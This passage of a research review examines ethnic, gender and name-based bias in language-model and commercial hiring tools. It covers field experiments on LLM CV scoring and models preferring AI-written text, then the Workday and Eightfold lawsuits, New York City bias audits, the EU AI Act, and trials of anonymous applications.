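| Black American | −1.8 | 0.84 | – |
| Turkish | −1.7 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Hispanic | −1.6 | 0.83 | – |
| Central African | −1.5 | 0.86 | 1.00 (Black applicants) |
| Arab | −1.4 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| White American | −1.0 | 0.93 | – |

White American names lost a point, so part of the penalty seems to be for any name unusual in Dutch. The groups also rank differently than they do among employers, who usually treat Arab applicants worst. Lippens concludes that GPT-3.5 generally discriminated less than human recruiters do. In Belgium, however, the ratios for GPT-3.5 and recruiters are practically the same for Turkish names, and recruiters on average treated Black applicants no worse than the majority. The comparison is also loose, because the studies used different names and applications.

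The cut-off affects how serious the bias looks. At 60 points, the model would invite 74.9% of applicants with Dutch names and 69.2% of the others, a ratio of 0.92. At 75, the rates are 18.8% and 16.0%. The gap in percentage points is smaller, but the ratio falls to 0.85. A gap of less than two points in the average score can therefore make the other applicants' invitation rate about one-seventh lower.

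The gap was slightly larger for jobs that required very good Dutch (1.9 points) than for those that required good Dutch (1.3 points). This resembles what Oreopoulos's recruiters said about employers, that they take a foreign name as a sign of weak language skills. Lippens found no overall difference between men and women, while one other audit of GPT-3.5 found that it favours women and another found that it favours men.

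Names within a group often differed more from each other than the group averages did. Among the Central African names, Tanguy Mangala averaged 69.7 points and Gaetan Bihsinga 62.6. Some of that gap must be chance, since each full name appeared only about 43 times on average and these two are striking examples picked from 812. Even so, an audit with only a few surnames could give a misleading result for the whole group.

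GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and comparable tests of newer models with immigrant surnames in Europe are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from Vohra and Ravikiran, who found no clear gap for Hispanic and Asian names, but they used names validated in the United States and applications written in English. For India, *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) reports that one study found models shortlisted applicants with dominant-caste names more often, while another changed names associated with caste, region and gender in interview transcripts and found no significant effect.

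## What language models infer from wording when names are removed

Researchers have tested whether language models can guess an applicant's background from the proxies left after the name is removed, and whether these proxies change the models' decisions.

### Small details that reveal ethnicity

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) had a language model write one nameless CV for each of 100 real job advertisements in Singapore. They made 40 versions of each CV by adding a few lines about languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman. For example, mosque volunteering suggested a Malay applicant, and a robotics club suggested a man. Each CV's qualifications and work history stayed the same across versions.

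The models identified ethnicity almost perfectly, with average F1 scores between 0.925 and 0.997. Gemini 3 Flash scored about 0.97 when given only the list of languages and 0.13 when given none of the added lines. It inferred gender mainly from activities and hobbies.

People could also infer ethnicity from the added lines. Tan and colleagues asked 32 working professionals to judge five CVs each. Without the added lines, they answered "cannot determine" for ethnicity 87.5% of the time. With all the lines visible, they identified ethnicity correctly in 154 of 160 cases and never mistook one group for another. Annotators who score CVs without names could therefore still react to ethnicity, at least when the clues are this stereotypical. The professionals did not say whom they would interview, so the study doesn't show whether ethnicity would have affected their choices.

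### The effect on selection

Eighteen models then compared each version with the same CV without the added lines, with ties allowed. In the 50 jobs that neither men nor women dominate, Chinese versions won 64.8% of comparisons, counting a tie as half a win, compared with 60.8% for Caucasian, 59.3% for Malay and 58.0% for Indian versions. All four figures are above 50%, so the models generally rated CVs higher with the added lines, but the size of the advantage varied by ethnic group.

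In a second test, the models scored every CV from 1 to 100, and the researchers checked which groups reached the top score for each job. The average group did so for about 30% of jobs, and the best and worst groups differed by about 6 percentage points. The groups ranked in largely the same order across models, with Chinese men usually near the top and Malay and Indian applicants near the bottom. Chance would produce some gap between the best and worst of eight groups, but it would not produce such similar rankings across models.

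The models may have been responding to the activities themselves, since a robotics club can suggest technical ability. Tan and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with four models and CVs that differed only in the languages listed. The Chinese version had the highest win rate with all four models, but its lead over the lowest-scoring group ranged from 0.8 percentage points for Mistral Small to 13.3 for GPT-5 mini.

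Even this test does not isolate ethnicity, because a language is also a skill. Mandarin may be useful in Singapore, where about three-quarters of residents are Chinese, even if the advertisement does not ask for it. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports a case where a language helped a minority applicant. A model rejected a CV for an IT job at Meta, then approved it after the researchers added fluent Spanish and some translation work.

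### Identical languages, different backgrounds

An employer could delete the list of languages along with the name. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested whether that would be enough, using 620 CVs for four professional occupations in Sydney. Every CV listed English as the only language. Explicit, moderate or faint clues in a short section on community work, activities and interests suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background.

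Nine open-weight models identified the right background in 75.7% of cases overall, but this average depends heavily on the mix of clues the researchers chose. Every model was right every time when the clues were explicit, but the rate ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% when they were faint.

The effect on decisions depended on whether the models could declare a tie. When they had to choose between two CVs, they selected applicants from minority backgrounds at 0.39 times the rate of Anglo applicants, which would be severe discrimination under the four-fifths rule. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models declared one in at least 94% of comparisons, and the disparity disappeared.

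A forced choice can turn a negligible preference into a large disparity. Suppose a model compares 100 pairs of applicants, rates 96 pairs equal, and prefers the Anglo applicant in three of the other four. If each tie counts as half a win for each applicant, Anglo applicants win 51 to 49, a ratio of 0.96 (49/51). If the model has to pick a winner, and a trivial feature of the text leads it to pick the Anglo applicant in 69 of the 96 equal pairs, they win 72 to 28, a ratio of 0.39 (28/72).

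Other results also suggest that the forced choices had little to do with merit. The models overwhelmingly picked whichever CV came first. They preferred CVs with a completed activities section to those without one. They chose CVs whose section had no ethnic clues slightly more often (64.8%) than CVs with any of the five ethnic versions (58.8% to 63.4%).

Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 ratio spurious, which is fair if the question is how the models rate the applicants. But if an employer has one interview slot and lets the model choose between two equal candidates, a consistent tie-break against one group harms that group, even if its cause is trivial.

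When the models scored each CV separately, any score difference between minority and Anglo applicants, averaged across the models, was below 0.13 points out of 100. Opposite biases in different models could partly cancel out in this average.

### Inferring a background and acting on it

In Chen and Xiao's experiment, the models could often identify an applicant's background when prompted, but these inferences barely affected the scores they gave. The models in Tan and colleagues' experiment could also infer ethnicity, but they treated the groups differently. The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the contrasting results.

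| | Tan and colleagues | Chen and Xiao |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 100 advertisements in Singapore | Four occupations in Sydney |
| Models | 18, commercial and open-weight | Nine, all open-weight |
| Languages on the CV | Different for each group | English only |
| Applicants' qualifications | Deliberate weaknesses | All essential criteria met |
| Main measures | Win rate, share of top scores | Win rate, average score, shortlisting |

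The list of languages probably explains part of the difference, since changing it alone shifted results in Singapore. The applicants' qualifications may matter too. Most of Chen and Xiao's models shortlisted every applicant, which left no room for a disparity, whereas a small preference can change the outcome for borderline applicants. Counting top scores also magnifies tiny differences, because a CV one point below the best counts as a loss. Forced choice does not explain the difference, because Tan and colleagues allowed ties.

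The choice of models may also contribute. Both studies include Qwen3-14B, which had one of the smaller gaps between groups in Singapore.

Chen and Xiao's result on scores is less reassuring for a tool trained on an employer's past decisions. A general-purpose model may apply no penalty, but one trained on biased labels can learn a penalty and apply it using the clues left in the CV, as the earlier formula for deleted names shows.

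### Does phrasing itself reveal origin?

The clues in both experiments were mostly facts about the applicant, such as a language or a club. The researchers also wrote them to be recognisable, and real CVs seem to be less revealing. In the master's thesis *Invisible Signals*, Buyreu Real (2025) trained a small language model on 834 donated CVs to predict whether the donor ever felt foreign in their country of residence. The model was right for 64% of CVs, compared with 62% for always guessing "no". Its average F1 score, which gives both groups equal weight, was 0.63.

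Place names were the most predictive, with an F1 score of 0.64 on their own, compared with 0.42 for words about skills and 0.51 for connecting words such as prepositions. These differences are rough, because the thesis reports the best of at least ten runs for each test. A control with all the word groups removed still scored 0.56, which should be impossible if the CVs were empty. Feeling foreign is also different from having a foreign surname.

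In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had several language models write German CVs from 30 real applicant profiles, each combined with 40 German or Turkish names. They then removed the names, neutralised gendered job titles and trained a simple classifier to predict which kind of name the model had been given.

The classifier guessed gender correctly for 82.5% of CVs written by GPT-4o mini and 87.7% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The strongest clue was "Fachkraft", a gender-neutral word for a specialist, which the models used more often for women. But the classifier could hardly tell CVs written for people with Turkish names from those for people with German names, with accuracies of 50.0% and 52.1% for the same two models. An applicant who uses AI to write a CV may therefore give a screening model clues to their gender, but apparently few to Turkish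 origin.

Both studies analysed words one at a time, so they would miss clues in how a sentence is built, such as a polite stock phrase translated literally from another language.

### How models judge interview answers

Interview answers contain more connected prose than CVs. In *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash score interview transcripts from 99 jobseekers in India and 95 in the UK, with names and places removed. On a five-point scale, median scores ranged from 2 to 2.75 for the Indian transcripts and from 2.75 to 3.25 for the British ones.

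Rao and colleagues suggest that the models favour Western ways of speaking. Scores fell as sentences grew longer, which could hurt people used to a more formal English. But after the researchers adjusted for sentence length, vocabulary, readability and expressions of confidence, the British transcripts still scored 0.44 points higher on whether to hire the person, so these features do not explain the whole gap.

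Differences between the two samples might explain why the models scored the Indian answers lower. The Indian participants were all students aged 18 to 23, while half of the British participants were 30 or older and may have had more work experience to describe. The transcripts were produced by speech-recognition software, which can make more mistakes with non-Western accents. The study also has no human ratings, so it cannot show whether the models undervalued the Indian answers. A better test would compare the same answers rewritten in different styles.

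### Models that prefer their own prose

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* used 2,245 CVs from before AI writing tools were common. Language models wrote a new version of the short summary at the top of each CV, based on the rest of its text. Each model then chose between its own summary and the applicant's, without seeing the rest of the CV.

The paper measures bias as the difference between the chance that the model picks its own summary, $p$, and the chance that it picks the human one:

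$$B = p - (1-p) = 2p - 1.$$

For the five larger models, $B$ was between 67% and 82% after adjusting for length, tone and other features of the text. This means they picked their own version about 84% to 91% of the time.

The models may favor machine-written prose in general rather than their own in particular. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own, and models' preferences for their own writing were weaker and less consistent against other models' writing than against human writing. In either case, applicants who write their own summaries are at a disadvantage. In a simulated shortlist for four interview slots, summaries written by the screening model were 23% to 60% more likely to be selected than human-written ones, depending on the occupation.

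Many applicants use AI only to polish what they have written. When the models revised the human-written summaries instead of replacing them, most still preferred the revised version, but by a smaller margin. Telling the models to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text reduced $B$ from 79% to 30% for Llama 3.3 70B, but only from 72% to 60% for DeepSeek-V3.

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, found that small open models are sensitive to presentation even when both applicants' CVs change in the same way. They kept the facts in synthetic CVs but added words, changed the structure, polished the text with AI or damaged the layout. These changes altered the result of 29% to 46% of comparisons between two applicants. That count includes ties that became wins as well as reversals, and about a fifth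 of the pairs were equally qualified.

These findings suggest that screening models could help or hurt applicants who write in a second language, depending on whether they use AI to polish their applications. AI removes the errors and unfamiliar phrasing that human readers penalise, and a screening model may reward the result. Applicants who don't use it fall further behind. With human employers, the evidence that non-native speakers gain more than native speakers from writing help is weak. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* found that such help improved non-native speakers' spelling more but did not lead to a larger increase in hires for them, although the estimates are imprecise.

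### Cover letters

An applicant's writing style can matter more in a cover letter than in a CV. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had 11 language models write letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, producing 5,500 letters. Nine of the models then scored the applications from 1 to 10.

When the evaluators saw only the letter, scores depended moderately on which model wrote it. Letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above the average for the same candidate, while those by Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, scored 0.53 points below. When the evaluators also saw the CV, the largest advantage fell to 0.12 points. The preference for AI-written CV summaries might shrink in the same way if the models saw the whole CV.

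A small difference can still keep someone from getting an interview. Pagan and colleagues simulated a contest in which the 25 stronger candidates for a job all used Llama 3.1 8B and the 25 weaker ones all used DeepSeek V3.2. On average, this pushed 1.8 more of the stronger candidates out of the top 25 than if everyone had used Llama. This was the worst result of all the pairings. Even when everyone used the same model, about two of the 25 stronger candidates lost their places.

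The evaluators scored letters higher mainly for closely matching the job advertisement, and also for being readable. A model can write such a letter for anyone, however well they know the language. But the study included no human-written letters and gave every candidate the same kind of gender-neutral name, so it does not test how a model would score a letter that an applicant wrote unaided in a second language.

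## Deployed hiring tools in court cases, official audits and law

Researchers can test how a public language model responds to different applicant names, but they seldom get access to the screening software that employers buy, and even less often to its training labels. Most evidence about deployed tools comes from press reports, lawsuits and audits required by law. Some of it suggests unequal outcomes, but none of it shows that biased annotators caused them.

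### Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool

The best-known case is an experimental tool at Amazon. Jeffrey Dastin described it in the Reuters article *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (October 2018), based on interviews with five people familiar with the project. From 2014, a team at Amazon built software that rated applicants from one to five stars. The software learned from patterns in CVs sent to the company over ten years, mostly by men. By 2015 the team had realised that the software was not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way.

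The software marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges, which Dastin's sources did not name. It also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon made the software neutral to the terms it had found, but could not rule out that others had the same effect. It had disbanded the team by early 2017. According to Dastin's sources, recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

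Amazon has not published the training data, the size of the penalties or the labels. The labels matter most here, because a mostly male set of CVs does not by itself produce a penalty for women. Suppose 800 men and 200 women apply and the firm hires 10% of each. A model trained on all 1,000 applications to predict who gets hired finds no difference between men and women. A model trained only on the 100 hires, to score applicants by their resemblance to those hires, favours men because 80 of the 100 are men. The penalty at Amazon could therefore have come from prejudiced recruiters or from a poor choice of training set.

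### The lawsuit against Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform since 2017 and every employer had rejected him. A judge dismissed the complaint in January 2024 but allowed Mobley to amend it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

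Mobley then amended his complaint. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let him pursue claims of disparate impact based on race, age and disability. Disparate impact means that a practice puts a group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it to. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday meant its tools to discriminate. At this stage a judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling was not a finding that the tools discriminate.

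Lin relied partly on the number of rejections and partly on their timing. Mobley applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m., which suggests that no human read the application. The rejection could have come from either a trained model or a fixed rule set by the employer, such as one that rejects anyone without a certain licence.

The rejections alone are also weak evidence of bias. If an applicant has a 5% chance of an interview per application, as at the company that Li, Raymond and Bergman studied, the chance of 100 rejections in a row is about 0.6%. If the chance of an interview is 2%, it rises to about 13%. Among millions of applicants, many will have such a run without any discrimination. To show a disparity, the plaintiffs need to know how similar applicants from other groups fared.

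Mobley's CV listed a degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and a graduation year of 1995. Lin found it plausible that the software could infer his race and age from these proxies.

In May 2025 Judge Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 or over that they could join the age claim. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers those who had applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 but were not recommended by its tools. In July she extended the group to people assessed by HiredScore, a company that Workday had bought in 2024. Workday can ask her to break up the group once the parties have exchanged more evidence.

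By April 2026 the plaintiffs numbered in the thousands, according to *Workday, AI Hiring Plaintiffs Dispute Need For Immediate Appeal* (Mealey's, 2026). The potential group is far larger. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, reports that employers using Workday's software rejected about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period, though this figure does not separate out the rejections that involved an AI feature.

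Three more named plaintiffs joined the case, adding claims of sex discrimination and claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. In March 2026 Lin found that the state-law claims had too little connection to California. The plaintiffs then amended those claims to say that Workday designs and controls its tools from its California headquarters, HR Dive (2026) reports. On 22 June 2026 Lin let the amended claims proceed. She also kept a disability claim. Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that this claim concerns "proxy indicators" of illness, such as gaps in employment.

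Lin dismissed the claim most relevant to foreign surnames, in which plaintiff FaithLinh Rowe alleged that she faced discrimination as an Asian American. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026) explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add this claim. The dismissal is therefore not evidence of how the tools treat Asian American applicants.

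Workday also wanted an appeals court to decide immediately whether federal age law allows job applicants to sue over disparate impact. Two other federal appeals courts have held that it does not. Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026) reported on 7 July that Lin had refused to allow the immediate appeal. The case therefore continues, but Workday could still raise the point in a later appeal. The table separates the parties' claims from what the court had decided by that date.

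| Point | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| The tools disadvantage applicants who are Black, female, disabled or over 40 | The plaintiffs allege this and Workday denies it. The court has not decided. |
| The tools learned from biased data | The plaintiffs allege this and Workday denies it. The court has not decided. |
| One tool, Candidate Skills Match, grades how well an applicant's skills fit the job | Workday confirmed this in written answers to the plaintiffs. |
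| Employers keep full control of their hiring | Workday maintains this. The plaintiffs allege that its tools reject people automatically. |
| A software vendor can be liable as an employer's agent | Lin has ruled that it can, if employers delegate part of their hiring to it. |

### What Workday's training data could reveal

The complaint alleges that a tool called Workday Assessment Connector can observe that an employer disfavours members of a protected group and then recommend that group's members less often, which is the mechanism examined in the earlier simulations. It also alleges that the algorithms learn only from a company's current employees, which would raise the same problem as the example of the 100 people hired. Workday's lawyers told Lin that the Connector only links employers to other companies' AI features, but according to the 2025 order, they offered no evidence for this.

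Candidate Skills Match seems to work differently. Workday says it extracts skills from the job advertisement and the application, compares them, and reports a match of "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". This description does not mention recruiters' past decisions. If it is complete, any disparity would have to come from another source, such as the software recognising skills less reliably when applicants describe them in unfamiliar wording.

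Disclosure of the training data could show what each model learned to predict, whose judgements it was trained on and whether those people saw applicants' names. Experts could then compare the labels given to applicants with similar CVs, or retrain the model without the suspect labels and see whether the disparity shrinks. They would still need an independent measure of ability to show that the labels were biased.

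The plaintiffs have so far had limited success in getting data. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) summarises a ruling of 29 May 2026 by Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler. She held that attorney–client privilege protects the data from Workday's own bias tests, because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Some of Workday's customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for applicant data, but she refused to make Workday hand over its customers' data, because it has no legal right to demand the data from them.

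Beeler did order Workday to produce the workforce reports it files with federal agencies, because Workday uses the same AI tools in its own hiring. These reports may reveal demographic disparities at Workday, but they cannot show what its models were trained on. The plaintiffs have also said they do not need applicants' names, so the data they are seeking could not be used to study surnames.

The privilege ruling means that outsiders cannot check Workday's main assurance. A spokesperson told HR Dive that the company rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups, and that the products consider only job qualifications. Even if they do consider only qualifications, biased labels could still distort how they weigh them.

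The plaintiffs could also win without anyone examining the labels. They have to identify a hiring practice and show that it caused a significant disparity. A comparison of recommendations by age might be enough, whether the disparity came from prejudiced recruiters or a badly designed feature.

### Arguments for and against vendor liability

US discrimination law applies to employers, and the main federal statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of one. In the 2024 order, Lin read this to cover companies to which employers delegate traditional hiring tasks, such as rejecting applicants, whether those companies use people or software to do the work. She distinguished Workday from the maker of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to filter out people over 40, because the spreadsheet plays no part in deciding whom to hire.

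Lin's main argument is that the law would have a gap if vendors were not liable. If a vendor secretly designed a tool to reject everyone who attended a historically Black college, employers who used it unknowingly would not have discriminated intentionally, so nobody would be liable. This argument is persuasive for intentional discrimination but weaker for the disparate-impact claims that remain in the case, because an employer can be liable for disparate impact without knowing about it.

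There are practical reasons to hold vendors liable for disparate impact too. The vendor often chooses the training data and the target, while an employer may be unable to inspect either. If only employers were liable, an applicant rejected by 100 of them would have to bring 100 cases, each with little data, even if one model produced all the rejections.

Workday argued that the word "agent" makes employers responsible for what their agents do, but does not make the agents themselves liable. It relied on *Miller v. Maxwell's International*, a 1993 appeals decision that individual supervisors are not personally liable. It also said any change to the law should come from legislators. Lin replied that *Miller* protected individual employees because they had limited resources and their employers could control them, and that neither reason applies to Workday.

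A stronger objection is that employers use these tools in very different ways. A commentary in the *Employee Relations Law Journal* questions whether most employers would say they delegate rejections to Workday (*Mobley v. Workday*, 2024). Customers can switch the AI features off or ignore them. If a model learned from one employer's prejudiced recruiters, that employer is better placed than the vendor to correct the labels. Responsibility could reasonably depend on who supplied the labels and who set the cut-off, but neither is public in the Workday case.

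California law is more favourable to plaintiffs. The state's supreme court held in *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks* (2023) that an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own part in regulated activities. Lin applied this in June 2026, so the plaintiffs do not first have to prove that a particular customer broke the law. A lawyer quoted by Sellers warns that employers also remain responsible for mistakes by the vendors they hire.

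### Eightfold and the right to see a score

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued another vendor, Eightfold AI, in a California court on 20 January 2026, in a case that does not depend on proving discrimination. In their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026), they allege that Eightfold gathers information about applicants from sources such as social media and scores them from 0 to 5 on their "likelihood of success". They argue that these scores are consumer reports under the Act, a 1970 federal law that also covers background checks. If they are right, Eightfold would have to make certain disclosures and let applicants see and dispute their reports.

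The complaint cites the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which said in 2024 guidance that collecting data to train a worker-scoring algorithm could bring a company under this law. The Bureau withdrew that guidance in May 2025, which weakens the argument, although the law has not changed.

The case moved to federal court, where Eightfold moved to dismiss it in April 2026. The company argued that it provides software for employers' internal use and analyses information that applicants supply themselves, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). In July it added that it neither compiles dossiers from outside sources nor sells reports, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026). The two sides therefore disagree about what the product does as well as what the law covers.

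If the plaintiffs win, an applicant could correct a report that lists the wrong degree. Biased labels would be much harder to detect from a single report, because every fact in it may be correct and an applicant who sees a score of 2.8 cannot tell whether it would have been 3.3 under another surname. Researchers could learn more if many applicants pooled their reports.

### Disparate-impact law after the 2026 memo

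Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, expressly allows disparate-impact claims. Once a plaintiff shows that a practice causes a disparity, the employer must show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt.

Label bias makes a hiring tool harder for an employer to defend in court. A close match between the tool's scores and recruiters' ratings is weak evidence for the employer, because the recruiters may have been biased. Evidence that the scores predict fairly measured job performance would be much stronger.

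The federal government has largely turned against disparate-impact liability. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 told agencies to give it low priority, and the Justice Department's June 2026 memo challenged its constitutionality. The memo guides the executive branch but does not bind the courts or repeal Title VII, so private lawsuits, which already mattered more than federal enforcement in this area, can continue. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that even before the executive order, the EEOC had brought no case of its own over an employer's use of AI, though it filed a brief supporting Mobley.

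Some states have gone in the opposite direction. California's regulations on automated hiring, in force since October 2025, confirm that the state's discrimination law covers these systems and require employers to keep the related data for four years. This data includes any used to develop or customise a system for a particular employer, so the requirement could preserve recruiters' labels for a later lawsuit. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 prohibits employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, and from using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups.

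The AI company xAI challenged Colorado's broader AI Act as unconstitutional, and the US Justice Department joined the case. On 27 April 2026 a federal judge suspended enforcement at the request of both sides, who thought the legislature might replace or amend the law before its start date of 30 June, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026).

### New York City's bias audits

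New York City has required bias audits of some hiring tools since 2023, under Local Law 144. An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year, and must publish a summary of the results. For tools that select or reject applicants, the auditor calculates the selection-rate ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. For tools that score applicants, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

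The median can be a poor guide to who gets an interview. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants in each of two groups score above it. The ratio is 1.0, a perfect result, but the ten highest scores could all belong to one group. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor one and keep using the tool.

The audits reveal especially little about how the tools treat applicants with foreign surnames. The city uses federal categories that count people of Middle Eastern or North African origin as white, so the applicants who face the largest penalty in the field experiments are counted in the group that usually does best. Auditors also do not have to examine the training labels, so an audit could find a very low ratio without identifying its cause.

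Few employers seem to publish audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports (5% of employers) and 13 of the notices that the law requires employers to give applicants. The compliance rate is unknown because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, employers decide for themselves whether theirs do, and outsiders don't know how many of the 391 used such a tool. Employers with bad results also have a reason to decide that the law does not apply to them, so the published ratios may look better than the true average.

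Official enforcement has not filled this gap. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that New York City's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

### The European Union's rules on labelling

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Article 10 requires providers, usually the vendors, to manage how they prepare the data used to develop such systems, including annotation and labelling. They must also examine the data for biases likely to lead to prohibited discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them.

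Article 10 also requires providers to state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. A vendor that trains on interview invitations would have to say whether it treats them as a record of recruiters' choices or as a measure of ability. Under strict conditions, the Act lets providers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias. Without such data, a vendor may be unable to compare labels between groups.

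The Act does not say how providers should test for label bias, and it does not require them to use several annotators per application or to hide applicants' names from annotators. A vendor could check that its data include enough applicants with foreign surnames without checking whether recruiters had marked them down. Providers must describe their labelling procedures in technical documentation, but they have to give it only to the authorities, on request, and not to applicants or researchers.

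The Act originally set these duties to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so vendors may have to comply later than the original date.

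## Tests of ways to reduce bias in labels

The AI Act makes vendors responsible for finding and mitigating bias in their data but lets them choose the methods. One obvious method is to hide names from the people judging applicants, so that a surname cannot affect the label. Governments in several countries have tried this, and it has sometimes left minority applicants worse off.

### Hiding names from the people who judge

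Between 2004 and 2006, two districts of the Swedish city of Gothenburg asked applicants for municipal jobs to fill in a form about their education and experience that left out name, gender and origin. Managers chose whom to interview from these forms alone, then saw the full applications. In *Do anonymous job application procedures level the playing field?*, Åslund and Nordström Skans (2007) compared these districts with one that kept the usual procedure, using data on 3,529 applicants for 109 positions. Under the usual procedure, applicants of non-Western origin were 9 percentage points less likely to get an interview than similarly qualified applicants of Swedish origin. In the anonymous districts, the difference was less than half a percentage point.

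The city did not choose the districts at random, and the estimated benefit of about 8 points has a 95% interval that runs from almost zero to 16. Anonymity did not measurably increase job offers to non-Western applicants. Managers may have discriminated once they met the applicants, but only 167 people received offers, which is too few to rule out a modest benefit. A developer with these records would do better to train on the interview decisions than on the job offers, because managers made the offers after learning who the applicants were.

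In a French trial, removing personal details from CVs widened the gap in interview rates between minority candidates and others. The public employment service ran the trial in 2009 and 2010, and *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) evaluated it. Firms with more than 50 employees could volunteer, and were randomly assigned to receive either ordinary CVs for a vacancy or CVs without names, addresses, ages and other personal details. Minority candidates were people with an immigrant background or an address in a deprived neighbourhood. Their interview rate was 2.4 percentage points below other candidates' with ordinary CVs and 13 points below with anonymous CVs, according to J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes*. The gap in hiring also widened, by 3.7 points.

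Part of the explanation is that the firms volunteered. About 62% of those invited agreed, and when these firms could see names, they were twice as likely to interview minority candidates as the firms that declined. Anonymity therefore kept employers who were already well disposed towards minorities from acting on it. Recruiters also seem to have excused gaps in employment history when they knew a candidate was from a minority, but to have counted the same gaps against anonymous candidates. The French government abandoned plans for compulsory anonymity in 2015, although J-PAL points out that a compulsory scheme would also cover less sympathetic firms and might have different effects.

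The French trial did not measure candidates' ability, so it is unclear whether decisions made with or without names would make better training labels. If minority candidates had gaps in employment because other employers had unfairly rejected them, the anonymous decisions were more biased. If the gaps were a sign of weaker skills, recruiters who could see names were too generous to these candidates.

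*Going blind to see more clearly* (Hiscox, Oliver and colleagues, 2017), an Australian trial, gives a clearer answer because everyone judged the same CVs. More than 2,100 public servants were asked to shortlist five of 16 invented candidates for a senior post. One group saw numbered CVs without names. Two other groups saw names, but the candidates' genders were swapped between them, so Gary Richards in one group was Wendy Richards in the other. Compared with the numbered version, a CV was 2.9% more likely to be shortlisted under a woman's name and 3.2% less likely under a man's. Names or details that indicated a minority background also made shortlisting more likely, by 5.8% for men and 8.6% for women.

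Hiscox and colleagues warn that anonymity could set back efforts to promote diversity. For someone collecting labels, however, the result shows that hiding names removed bias. The CVs were identical, so the differences in their labels were bias in favour of women and minorities. An employer may want to favour underrepresented groups, but a label meant to record ability should not include that preference. The public servants knew they were in a study, so they may have behaved better than they would in real recruitment.

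IZA's *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination*, an overview of trials in seven countries, concludes that anonymity can help only where discrimination is high and may merely postpone it to a later stage. Postponement matters less for paid annotators, who never meet the applicants. In the closest test of their situation, by Avery and colleagues, hiding first names almost closed the gender gap in scores. An equivalent test with foreign surnames would also need to deal with proxies for ethnicity, since the professionals in the Singapore study could infer ethnicity from nameless CVs.

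Anonymity may also change who applies, and therefore who is in the training data. *Discrimination, Rejection, and Willingness to Apply* (Boring, Coffman and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment in which hiding gender and age led more people who did not fit the stereotype for a coding task to apply for it.

### Rubrics, training and several annotators

The French result suggests that annotators need guidance on how to interpret what they can still see, such as a gap in employment. A scoring rubric gives this guidance by replacing a general question, such as "How good is this applicant?", with specific ones, such as "Does the applicant have two years of payroll experience?" Specific questions leave less room for a reaction to a surname to affect the score, but it can still do so if the rubric includes a vague item such as "communication skills".

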